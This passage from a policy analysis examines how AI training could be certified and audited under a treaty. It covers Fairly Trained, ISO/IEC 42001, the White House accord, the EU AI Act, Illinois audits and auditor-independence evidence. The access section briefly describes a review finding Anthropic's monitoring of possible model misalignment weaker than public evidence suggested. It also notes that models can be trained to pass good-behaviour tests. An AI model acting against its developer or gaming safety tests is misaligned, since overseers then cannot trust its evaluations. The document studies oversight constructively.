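Wren, the invented medical model, might qualify for this certificate if the hospitals owned the copyright in the doctors' notes and had sold the data broker the right to license them. Wren's developer had a contract with the broker, and none of the four categories mentions the people whom the data describes. A careful reviewer could object that the broker had no right to supply patients' records without their consent. But Fairly Trained designed the certificate to protect creators, and a treaty could not assume that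 it would also protect patients.

### Who holds the certificate

Fairly Trained launched with nine certified companies working on images, music and singing voices, including the image-generation company BRIA AI and the music companies Boomy and Endel. It then announced five more, including the makers of a language model and of speech models. The current number may be higher or lower than 14, since companies can join at any time and certificates must be renewed every year.

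OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, which make the models that most people use, are not among the 14. Each has defended training on copyrighted work without permission as fair use, so their main models could not qualify unless they were retrained on different data.

KL3M, a language model from the legal technology company 273 Ventures, is some evidence that a developer can train such a model without relying on fair use. The company drew on about 350 billion tokens of legal, financial and regulatory documents, while leading developers use tens of trillions of tokens. It is still unclear whether anyone could build a leading general-purpose model this way, and a company that tried would have to pay for a lot of text that its competitors take for free.

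Universal Music Group and the Association of American Publishers supported the scheme's launch, and the association's president sat on the advisory committee. Music and book publishers earn money from licences, so they have a commercial reason to favour a standard that requires them. This doesn't make the standard wrong, but a treaty body would want people with other interests involved in setting it.

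### What CertifAIEd and ISO/IEC 42001 attest

Two better-known certificates cover different things about an AI developer. IEEE, the engineers' body behind the IEEE 7000 design standard, certifies the ethical properties of AI products through its CertifAIEd programme. Its assessors apply criteria on transparency, accountability, privacy and algorithmic bias. For Wren, they might look at whether doctors can tell how it reached a summary, whether it makes more mistakes about some groups of patients, and who is responsible for correcting them. Under the privacy criteria, they might also ask about the patient records. But the certificate covers the product, which can be transparent and fair even if its developer had no right to some of the data.

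ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, is a standard for a company's management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews it uses to run its AI work. An outside certification body examines the system, usually returns every year for a smaller check, and repeats the full audit after three years. The standard's list of controls includes recording where data came from, but the company decides which controls are relevant and has to justify any it leaves out. The auditor checks a sample of evidence that staff follow the procedures.

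An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not prove that a company licensed its training data. Anthropic obtained one in January 2025, and that September it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit from authors over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries in 2021 and 2022. The settlement doesn't make the certificate false, because the downloads came years before it and an auditor of a management system would not normally go back through a company's old datasets.

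A hospital that wanted to know what data Wren was trained on would therefore get little help from either certificate. ISO/IEC 42001 could make this easier to find out later, because a company with good procedures is more likely to have kept the training record.

### The White House accord

The leading American developers have promised a different kind of outside check, on safety. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is Trump's term for AI. The chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed for their companies, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI now belongs to SpaceX.

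*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control set out in the two-page document. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended) during training and after release. The monitoring should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and the company should make sure that its models don't break into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls. Finally, an independent committee of the company's board should receive the reports and make sure that the company addresses their findings.

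Because the controls apply during training, the accord overlaps with the safety tests that a training standard might require. The four layers don't cover consent, copyright or raters' pay. If Wren's developer had signed, its use of the patient records would have broken none of the commitments.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements and has no stated penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies were "really going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). It is hard to see how they would police each other, since the auditors report to each company's own board. The promises may also have required little new action. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) notes that the companies were already taking some of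 the steps or had previously committed to them.

The government's AI task force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, adopted a charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. Clayton also helps run a working group on the accord, and another member is building a system for companies to report incidents. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports or a failure to take responsibility, but their first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

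On 3 December the task force met the six companies and agreed on deadlines. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the companies also "will aim" to have a board committee meet by that January date to review compliance.

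These dates are progress, but a company could hire its auditor a month before it had any minimum standards for the auditor to use, and those standards will be internal. The commitments remain voluntary, and there is no date by which the auditors must finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, criticises the accord for leaving companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight, and the timetable has not changed that so far.

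### The case for industry schemes

Voluntary schemes can start quickly. The accord's companies are due to have auditors about three months after signing, while the Council of Europe's AI convention is still not in force more than two years after it opened for signature. The comparison is unfair to the convention, because the accord needed no parliament's approval and left the difficult terms undefined. Still, Fairly Trained was reviewing applications before most governments had settled their positions on training data.

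Companies also know more than governments about how their models work. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues that AI companies already have internal safety systems, and that they need independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator under White House control. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in September, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body that would test advanced models before release. The idea came from an essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers.

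FINRA is a private body funded by the industry, but American law requires most brokers that deal with the public to join. It can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises it. A similar body for AI could combine the industry's expertise with power over companies that would rather not join. Hassabis's comparison is therefore a better argument for regulation with industry help than for leaving the industry alone. Steele (2026) draws a similar lesson from finance in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, arguing that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

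Certificates would also help buyers. A hospital cannot inspect the training of every model it might use, and a hundred hospitals that each tried would mostly repeat one another's work. A shared certificate would spare them this duplication if they could trust it. The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, and a company called AIUC now offer a similar service, which Desai (2026) describes in *Schellman CEO*. It pairs SOC 2, an established examination of a service company's controls, with technical tests of AI agents that the assessors repeat every quarter. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments, so she has a stake in the growth of this market. The tests cover what an agent does and would not establish where its training data came from.

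A voluntary scheme can also serve as a draft for later law. The accord's signatories wrote that in time it "may make sense to codify" its steps. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, though one that leaves questions open. Even a small scheme can give drafters useful practical experience. Fairly Trained, for example, has had to decide whether a record label can consent for a musician, and what to do about a model that learned from another model's output. If a treaty left those questions unanswered, they would come up in its first disputed case.

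### What voluntary labels have achieved elsewhere

Voluntary labels tend to attract companies that already comply. In its launch announcement, Fairly Trained invited applications from developers whose models didn't rely on scraping or fair use, so its first certificates probably changed very little about how anyone trained a model. They did help buyers tell companies apart, which was the stated aim. For a treaty, it also matters whether a label changes developers' behaviour.

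The evidence on whether certification protects forests is mixed. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) certifies forests whose managers meet its environmental and social rules. *Does Eco-Certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?* (Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter, 2018) tracked Mexican forests before and after certification, compared them with uncertified ones, and could not detect any effect on deforestation. *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia* (Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak, 2015) compared villages in certified logging areas with similar villages in uncertified ones, and estimated that certification had reduced deforestation by five percentage points between 2000 and 2008. Certification can therefore do some good, but the drafters of an agreement should not assume that it will.

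Researchers in those studies could also use satellite images to check whether forests were still standing, including forests whose owners had never applied for a certificate. AI researchers would have no comparable record of the data used to train uncertified models.

A label changes behaviour more easily if customers will pay for it. In *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade* (2015), Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira tested this in 26 stores of an American grocery chain by putting a Fair Trade label on some coffee and a meaningless label on the rest. Sales of the two most popular coffees were almost 10% higher with the Fair Trade label. When the researchers raised the price of the labelled coffees, customers kept buying the more expensive one after an 8% increase, but sales of the cheaper one fell by 30% after a 9% increase.

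AI buyers may be harder to persuade than coffee drinkers. Certified coffee does the same job as any other coffee, while a model trained only on licensed text may write worse code or miss more diagnoses. Some buyers also care more about the risk of a lawsuit than about whether authors consented. Large developers can offer these customers an indemnity, a promise to cover their legal costs if a copyright owner sues. This gives buyers much of the protection they wanted from a certificate but does nothing for authors. Public bodies and publishers are more promising customers for certified models, because they may have to defend their choice of supplier in public.

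A company may also earn a label with good paperwork while its practices fall short of the standard. In August 2012, the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi obtained certification under SA8000, a private standard for working conditions that covers fire safety. A fire there the following month killed more than 250 people, many of them trapped behind barred windows and locked exits. Auditors of AI training could similarly miss a folder of patient records on a company's servers, which is harder to spot than a locked exit.

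This kind of failure can leave people worse off than no certificate would, because the label reassures buyers who might otherwise have asked questions. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people. Desai describes how this could happen under the accord, which doesn't define who may act as an auditor or what independence means. A developer and its evaluator could agree on a narrow scope, and customers could then take the evaluator's favourable report as an endorsement of the whole system. The developer pays for the report, and the evaluator may even have helped design the controls.

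With Fairtrade labels, it is at least clearer what auditors have examined. Fair Trade Certified's *A Guide to Fair Trade Certification for Companies* explains that auditors examine the producer, such as a farm or factory, and the brand only gets a licence to use the label. Shoppers often assume that the brand holds the certificate, but anyone can check which an organisation has, because the public register in Fairtrade International's *Fairtrade Finder* lists certification and licensing separately.

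AI certificates need the same distinction, because the company that sells a medical chatbot often didn't train the model inside it. A useful register would name the developer, the exact version of the model and the standard it met. Without these details, "ethically trained" will be as hard to verify as "sustainable" is in the clothing trade, where the term has no independent verification standard, according to the US Department of Labor's *Example in Action*.

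### What a treaty would have to add

If Fairly Trained turned Wren down today, the developer would lose a submission fee of at most $500 and could still sell to hospitals in country B. A treaty would first have to give the certificate legal effect. The parties could ban the sale of certain models without a certificate, or start by promising that their own hospitals and ministries would buy only certified models. Public purchasing rules would be easier to agree on, and they would give developers a reason to apply even if private customers would not pay more for certified models. But public purchasing rules would not cover models that developers never offered to a government. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) similarly concludes that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight.

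The EU has tried industry certification with biofuels. A fuel producer can use a certificate from a private scheme to prove that it meets the EU's sustainability rules, provided the European Commission has recognised the scheme. This gave private certificates commercial value, and the EU did not have to build a worldwide inspectorate. But the European Court of Auditors, in *The EU System for the Certification of Sustainable Biofuels* (2016), found the system not fully reliable. The Commission had recognised schemes that did not properly verify whether fuel labelled as made from waste actually was, and it did not supervise the schemes once they were running. The parties to an AI treaty would have to test a scheme before recognising it, keep checking it afterwards, and be willing to withdraw recognition.

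They would also have to say which part of the training standard each certificate covers. A Fairly Trained certificate could count as evidence on copyright and creators' consent. The developer would still need to prove that it had the patients' consent, paid its raters properly and ran its safety tests. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate might let an assessor spend less time on the developer's procedures, but the developer should still have to show its data.

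The redrafted clause has assessors sample the training files themselves, so developers would have to keep the files long enough to be sampled. Fairly Trained could not do this at its present prices. The extra cost would be small compared with the cost of training a leading model, but it could make certification unaffordable for a two-person music company. The parties might therefore require full sampling only for developers above a certain size or for sensitive data. Wren's records are medical, so its developer would face full sampling whatever its size.

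A yearly renewal is also too slow for models that developers retrain every few weeks. The certificate would have to name a saved version of the model. If a later training run added data, the developer would have to provide at least an updated dataset list and a sample of the new files before selling the result as certified. Otherwise, the company could get Wren certified in January, add the broker's records in February, and still sell the model as certified.

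## Choosing assessors and keeping them independent

A treaty that gave certificates legal force would give developers a strong reason to want a lenient assessor, since they could lose access to a market if they failed. Drafters can let developers assess themselves, let them hire any private assessor, require them to hire one that a public authority has approved, or assign the work to a public body.

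Self-assessment costs the least, and the people who ran a training run know it best. It can work where a false declaration is likely to be exposed and carries a heavy penalty. The company that trained Wren, the hypothetical medical model, would have had little reason to fear exposure, because only its own staff and the data broker knew about the patient records.

A private assessor has no past decisions to defend, and one that assesses many developers learns to recognize suspicious files. But it also wants its contract renewed, and a developer that dislikes its findings can hire another assessor. *Accreditation* is the official approval of an assessor as competent and independent. The authority can withdraw it, which gives the assessor something to lose, but the developer still chooses and pays the assessor.

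A public body doesn't need the developer's fees, and the law can give it the power to demand files. But it can struggle to hire, because people who can examine a large training run can usually earn far more at an AI company. A government that wants its companies to succeed may also underfund it or discourage it from investigating thoroughly.

### Conformity assessment under the EU's AI Act

The EU uses a mixture of these arrangements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Before selling such a system, the developer must show in a *conformity assessment* that the system meets the AI Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. High-risk systems include stand-alone ones in fields such as hiring, education and migration, and AI in products, such as medical devices, that already need an outside safety check.

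Under the Act as adopted in 2024, most developers of stand-alone systems assess themselves. The maker of a hiring tool, for example, checks its own procedures and technical documents and signs a declaration. Biometric systems, which identify or classify people by their physical traits, need an outside assessor unless the developer has fully applied the official technical standards, in which case it may assess itself. If police or immigration authorities will use the system, the assessor is a public regulator instead of a private body. For AI in products, existing product law determines who does the assessment.

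The EU calls its approved outside assessors *notified bodies*. An assessor applies to an authority in its own country, usually with an accreditation certificate. It must show that it has insurance and competent staff, and is independent of the developers it assesses and their competitors. It may not sell consultancy that conflicts with its assessments. The authority then notifies the European Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object if the assessor is accredited and two months if it relies on other evidence. A treaty could copy this procedure, which gives other countries a say in who may issue certificates that they will have to accept.

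The Act's requirements are broad, so European standards bodies write technical standards that fill in the detail, and the Commission publishes references to those it accepts. If a system follows one of these standards, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, which is called a *presumption of conformity*. Following a data-quality standard that didn't mention consent, for example, would establish nothing about consent. The presumption spares developers and assessors from arguing each time about what "sufficiently representative" data means. It also gives a lot of influence to whoever writes the standards, and industry experts do much of that work.

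Whether Wren needs an outside assessment can depend on how it is classified. In the EU, software meant to inform diagnosis or treatment usually counts as a medical device and needs an outside assessment by a notified body. If the company described Wren as a tool that only condenses notes, it could argue that Wren was not a medical device and might avoid any outside assessment.

A notified body that did examine Wren could see the full training data. Developers must also keep track of where their data came from and the original purpose for collecting any personal data in it, so the assessor would have good grounds to ask how hospital treatment records ended up with a broker. If the training data failed the Act's requirements, the company would have to retrain Wren before applying again.

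An approved assessor can still miss a fraud, as the EU found with medical devices. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone while a German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, certified its quality system. The assessors announced their visits in advance. Purchase records might have revealed the fraud, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that the rules then in force did not generally require notified bodies to examine business records, test devices or make surprise visits. EU law now requires unannounced visits to device makers. In Wren's case the purchase record would be the broker's invoice, so a treaty should require assessors to examine invoices as well as the developer's own list of datasets.

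Most of the EU's system for AI has yet to start. The 2026 amendments postponed the rules for high-risk stand-alone systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The rules for AI in products will apply from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Systems already on the market by the relevant date get a grace period. Under the original Act, this lasts for most of them until the developer significantly changes the design, so companies may hurry to sell before the deadline.

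General-purpose models don't go through conformity assessment, though their developers have separate duties on copyright and data summaries. Treaty drafters can therefore borrow the EU's well-developed way of approving assessors, but the EU has no certificate for the training runs most people have in mind when they talk about ethical AI.

### Illinois's audit law

Illinois will require outside audits of the largest developers, but for a narrower purpose. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says that a large developer must hire an independent third party to audit it every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The law covers companies that make the most advanced models and earned more than $500 million in the preceding year, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. California and New York have similar safety laws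 that do not require outside audits.

The auditor checks whether the company meets the law's requirements for its "framework", a published plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), this plan must cover how the company secures unreleased models and makes sure that staff follow the plan. The company writes the plan itself, so it could pass the audit with a fairly undemanding one. The audit also doesn't cover whether authors or patients consented to the use of their data.

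According to the technology vendor Carahsoft, the law bars the auditor from having a financial interest in the developer and requires a summary and a redacted report to be published within 30 days. Publication makes it harder to hide a bad result. But an auditor who owns no shares in the developer may still want to be hired again the next year. The fines are also small for companies of this size. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation, which is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the law covers, and $3 million for later violations.

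### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid

There is good experimental evidence that the way assessors are paid matters, though it comes from audits of factories. The Indian state of Gujarat required polluting plants to get an annual environmental audit from a state-approved private auditor, whom the plant chose and paid. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement over two years.

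They took 473 plants and randomly chose 233 for the new arrangement, leaving the others under the old one. In the treatment group, the researchers made several changes together:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, so a plant could not reward a friendly report.
- Independent engineers measured some of the same chimneys and pipes again soon after the auditor's visit.
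- In the second year, auditors whose readings were more accurate earned more.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while independent measurements put the figure at 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the treatment group were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. The plants they audited then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the plants' pollution readings varied), which was a modest but real improvement.

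The state had already approved the auditors in both groups, so accreditation by itself had not kept them honest. The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and re-measurement together, so they can't fully separate the effect of random assignment from the effects of the other two. A treaty body would be safest adopting all the measures together.

Having a second assessor check the first one's work should be even more effective for AI training than for factory emissions. A chimney's emissions can change between visits, but a training file stays the same if the developer keeps it, so the second assessor can check exactly what the first one saw. If the first assessor reported no missing consent forms in 4,000 records and the second found 200 missing from a fresh sample of the same size, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

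Other parts of the Gujarat scheme carry over less well to AI. The engineers there knew where the chimneys were, whereas an AI assessor may not know that a dataset exists. They also measured a physical quantity, but two assessors who disagree about whether a model is "fair" can't settle it by taking a reading. A plant that failed an audit faced a regulator that could close it down. Assigning assessors at random would probably make their reports about a foreign developer more honest, but the developer might not change its behaviour if no government was prepared to act on those reports.

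The AI industry is also much smaller. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that independence rules in other fields often treat a client as a concern once it provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. An auditor that worked only for the six companies in the White House accord and charged them equally would get about 17% of its fees from each. It would need other clients or a higher limit. Payment from a common fund would ease the problem, because no single company could cut off the auditor's income.

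Drawing auditors by lot also requires a long enough list of competent auditors. Many of the people best qualified to examine a leading developer have worked for one and own its shares. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they examine and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. Where a long waiting period would exclude too many former employees, they suggest letting these people work as specialists on a narrow task, under a lead auditor who has no such ties. They also want a body that inspects the auditors, modelled on the one the United States created for auditors of company accounts after the Enron scandal. Such a body seems essential in a treaty, since a government is unlikely to revoke the accreditation of an assessor that has just cleared its largest exporter.

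### How much an assessor gets to see

Even an honest assessor can reach the wrong conclusion if the developer controls what it sees. Neither Wren's answers nor the developer's list of datasets would reliably reveal the patient records. To be reasonably sure, the assessor would need to examine the invoices and the files that the training software read, and to interview staff without a manager in the room.

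Reviews of Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, show that access to internal information can change an assessor's conclusions. One of them, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developer's intentions. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report, which contained examples left out of the public version. These examples made them think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

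Their best guess was still that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such damage rather than because of the safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Someone with only the public version could have reached the same verdict on the risk while trusting the monitoring too much. This matters for a treaty because the verdict would stop being true once the models became more capable.

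The terms of that review would be unacceptable for a compulsory certificate, because Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its comments, but a treaty can't depend on a company choosing not to use a veto. The reviewers expected different terms in future. Five days before their review came out, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff were getting access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six of them now work in the company's offices on company equipment.

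Assessors now have better access, but they cannot always publish the evidence they see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know that important evidence is missing, but they have to rely on METR's interpretation of it, and METR found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

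METR has some credibility because it has disagreed with Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) found that another of the company's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion. Still, a rival government would hardly accept a redacted report from an organisation that the developer had invited in. A treaty would need a short list of people, including some from other countries, who could read the whole report but would have to keep it secret. Assessors could protect trade secrets by working on monitored computers at the developer's premises, much as buyers' advisers do when examining confidential files before a merger.

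The assessor also needs a way to respond to a refusal of access. Brundage and colleagues propose that an auditor denied access without good reason should assume the missing evidence is unfavourable, which is called drawing an adverse inference. Financial auditors have similar rules. If Wren's developer would not open its purchasing records, the assessor could then refuse the certificate without proving what the records contained.

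More access won't help much where nobody knows how to interpret the evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are discussing auditing before the science is ready, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. A developer can score well on tests of good behaviour by training its model to pass them. Her objection applies to only part of what a training standard might cover. Ordinary auditing can check consent forms and raters' pay, so a treaty could make those certificates compulsory while the methods for assessing safety were still improving.

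### Assurance levels, up to one meant for treaties

A buyer or a foreign government needs to know how thorough an assessment was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate this. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote outside audits of AI companies (Fortune, 2026). The costs below are loose estimates.

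| Level | Duration | What the auditor sees | What it could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Versions of one system, plus some internal information | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Samples of training logs, part of the training data, staff from several teams | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
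| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data, and any decision it wants to examine | Tampered monitoring equipment, collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything above, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors mostly take the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, but still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. AAL-2 would not be enough for Wren if the developer had hidden the broker's files, because the developer could easily show an auditor only a part of the training data that left those files out. At AAL-3, auditors can examine all of the data, and someone other than the company must pay them.

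Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-4 as "treaty-grade". It is meant to be reliable even if a wealthy and determined developer, perhaps with its government's help, tries to cheat. Several teams with no connections to each other would check the same company, and employees who revealed hidden computing could earn a reward. It would also rely on evidence from chips and cryptography that does not depend on the developer's word. They intend it mainly for cooperation between rivals such as the United States and China on basic safety rules.

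Such an audit was not possible when the proposal was published in January 2026. According to the proposal, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon. It describes both dates as uncertain, and treaty drafters should probably treat them as optimistic.

Not every rule needs AAL-4. A treaty could require a lower level where workers, authors or patients have a good chance of exposing a breach, and reserve the most intrusive audits for rules whose violation could do irreversible harm. For example, raters know if a developer underpays them, and some will complain, but if it hides a dangerous training run, other countries may have no second chance to find out. The levels would also need some adaptation, because their designers had safety and security in mind rather than copyright or wages.

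Even AAL-1 costs at least 46 times the $6,500 first-year fee that Fairly Trained charges its largest applicants. Few small developers could afford AAL-1, which is another reason to share the cost through a fund that larger developers pay more into.

### Finding rare violations in billions of documents

Even an assessor with full access can't read all of a modern training set, so it has to take samples. China's standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), has an appendix of reference methods for this. For each type of data, such as text or images, an assessor draws at least 4,000 items at random and checks them by hand for illegal or harmful content. At least 96% must pass. The assessor also runs automatic checks, such as keyword searches, on at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that must pass.

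The manual check is good at measuring common problems. A dataset passes if a sample of 4,000 items contains at most 160 bad ones. If 5% of the dataset is bad, the sample will contain 200 bad items on average, and the dataset will pass less than 1% of the time. If 3% is bad, the sample will contain 120 on average, and the dataset will almost always pass.

It is poor at finding rare problems. Suppose that one document in 10,000 breaks a rule. A document drawn at random then has a 0.9999 chance of being clean, and the chance that all 4,000 are clean is

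0.9999⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.67.

The assessor would have about a 67% chance of finding no bad documents. If the training set contained 10 billion documents, a million of them would break the rule. Even if the assessor found one, the dataset would still pass, because one bad document in 4,000 is far below the 4% that the test allows.

An assessor who wants a 95% chance of finding at least one bad document needs to sample roughly 3/*p* documents, where *p* is the share that are bad. If one in 10,000 is bad, the sample is 30,000 documents. Checking them at two minutes each would take one person 1,000 hours, or about half a working year. A large developer could afford that, but if violations were ten times rarer, the check would take ten times as long.

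Assessors can usually find violations with less work by searching where they are likely. Suppose that one document in 10,000 is bad, and that an automatic filter flags 90% of the bad documents and mistakenly flags 1% of the good ones. Only about one flagged document in 112 would be bad, but that is still about 90 times the rate in the whole dataset. An assessor who checked 4,000 flagged documents by hand would almost certainly find some bad ones, and should expect about 36. An assessor who checked 4,000 documents chosen at random would usually find none.

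A filter can recognise a medical record from its wording, but an assessor has to compare the record with a consent form to tell whether the patient agreed to its use. The Chinese methods include a check of this kind for data from a service's users. The assessor samples at least 10% of the items or at least 1,000 of them, and every one must have a record of the user's authorisation. Where the developer collected data itself, the assessor checks at least 1,000 items for collection records, then another 100 for material whose owner had forbidden its collection. If 1% of the data were forbidden material, a sample of 100 would miss it about 37% of the time.

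The pass mark therefore has to suit the rule, as in the redrafted clause, where a single medical record without consent is enough to fail a run. The assessor should also choose the random sample itself, after the developer has handed over a fixed list of files. If the developer knew in advance which files the assessor would open, it could make sure those were in order.

### When a certificate should lapse

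A compulsory certificate also needs rules on when it stops being valid. Under the EU's AI Act as adopted in 2024, a notified body's certificate lasts up to four years for stand-alone systems and up to five for AI in products, and the developer can apply to renew it after a new assessment. A *substantial modification* requires a new assessment at once. However, if a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the developer planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. This exception would be risky for medical data, because Wren's developer could describe its plan as "regular updates with new clinical text" and later add the broker's records.

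China's service standard requires developers to have a procedure for repeating their own safety assessment after important updates. Brundage and colleagues go further and propose certificates that automatically become invalid when the facts behind them change. Each certificate would specify which changes to the model or its safety settings trigger a new review. They acknowledge that nobody has agreed on how large a change must be to trigger one.

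Under a training standard, whether a certificate still applies after a model is changed depends on what the assessor certified. A finding about consent should lapse for any new version trained on data outside the certified list, however small the addition. Compressing the model to run on cheaper hardware, with no new data, would not affect this finding. Training a smaller model on Wren's answers would require a new certificate, because those answers are training data.

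A finding about safety can go out of date even if the model's parameters never change. The developer might connect the model to a hospital's prescribing system or switch off a filter, or a researcher might discover a new way to get around its safeguards. Safety certificates should therefore expire after a short fixed period, perhaps a year, and be reviewed sooner after any such event. If the developer publishes the parameters for download, the certificate should cover only that exact file, because the developer can't answer for versions that others train further.

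Some discoveries should end a certificate regardless of its date. If an employee revealed that the broker's records had been in Wren all along, the assessor should be able to cancel the certificate retroactively, so that the company could not claim to have sold a certified model in the meantime. If an assessor lost its accreditation for taking bribes, another assessor should re-examine every certificate it had issued, starting with those for medical and other sensitive uses.

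The parties would also have to decide what happens to customers when a certificate lapses. A hospital that relied on Wren every day could not safely replace it overnight. The treaty could stop new sales immediately and give existing users a few months to switch. Those users would have to stop immediately only if continued use endangered patients. The developer should pay for the switch, or it would have little reason to report a lapse promptly.

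## Certifying countries instead of AI systems

The reliability of an AI model's certificate depends on the government that approved the assessor. If country A supervises its assessors loosely, hospitals in country B will rely on certificates that provide little assurance, and country B cannot easily find out. *Jurisdictional certification* addresses this problem by having an international body examine a country's oversight of AI and certify the country, while the country's own regulator remains responsible for individual models and companies.

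*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out a detailed plan for an International AI Organization (IAIO), which would certify countries and ask its members to restrict trade with uncertified ones. The plan covers civilian AI, which excludes systems built under direct state authority for military or intelligence use, and focuses on models capable enough to threaten public safety. Most of the paper's twelve authors came from universities and think tanks, but two worked for Microsoft, a company that such a regime would regulate.

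### What the International AI Organization would do

The IAIO would write its standards with national regulators, AI companies and academics. Trager and colleagues doubt that it should belong to the United Nations, because the great powers' interests in AI diverge. They outline an independent non-profit instead. Its board would include technical experts, civil society groups, and states with and without leading AI companies. The IAIO could also copy the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which reserves ten board seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. Leading AI states might refuse to join without reserved seats, but other countries could fairly object that the states with the most to regulate would then have the most influence over the rules.

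To earn a certificate, a country would have to put the standards into its own law and show that it could reliably enforce them. As one possible standard, Trager and colleagues suggest that each country require three licences:

- **For a model** trained with more than a set amount of compute, such as 10²⁴ operations. The developer would tell the regulator in advance how it planned to train the model, on what data and on which hardware. The developer or an outside firm would then assess the risks.
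- **For a company** that trains such models. It would have to show that its systems were secure and that it had followed the rules before.
- **For a data centre** with more than, for example, 1,000 advanced chips. It would have to account for every chip it bought and turn away unlicensed developers.

That compute threshold is a tenth of the one in the EU's AI Act, so some models not covered by the EU's rules on systemic risk would need a licence.

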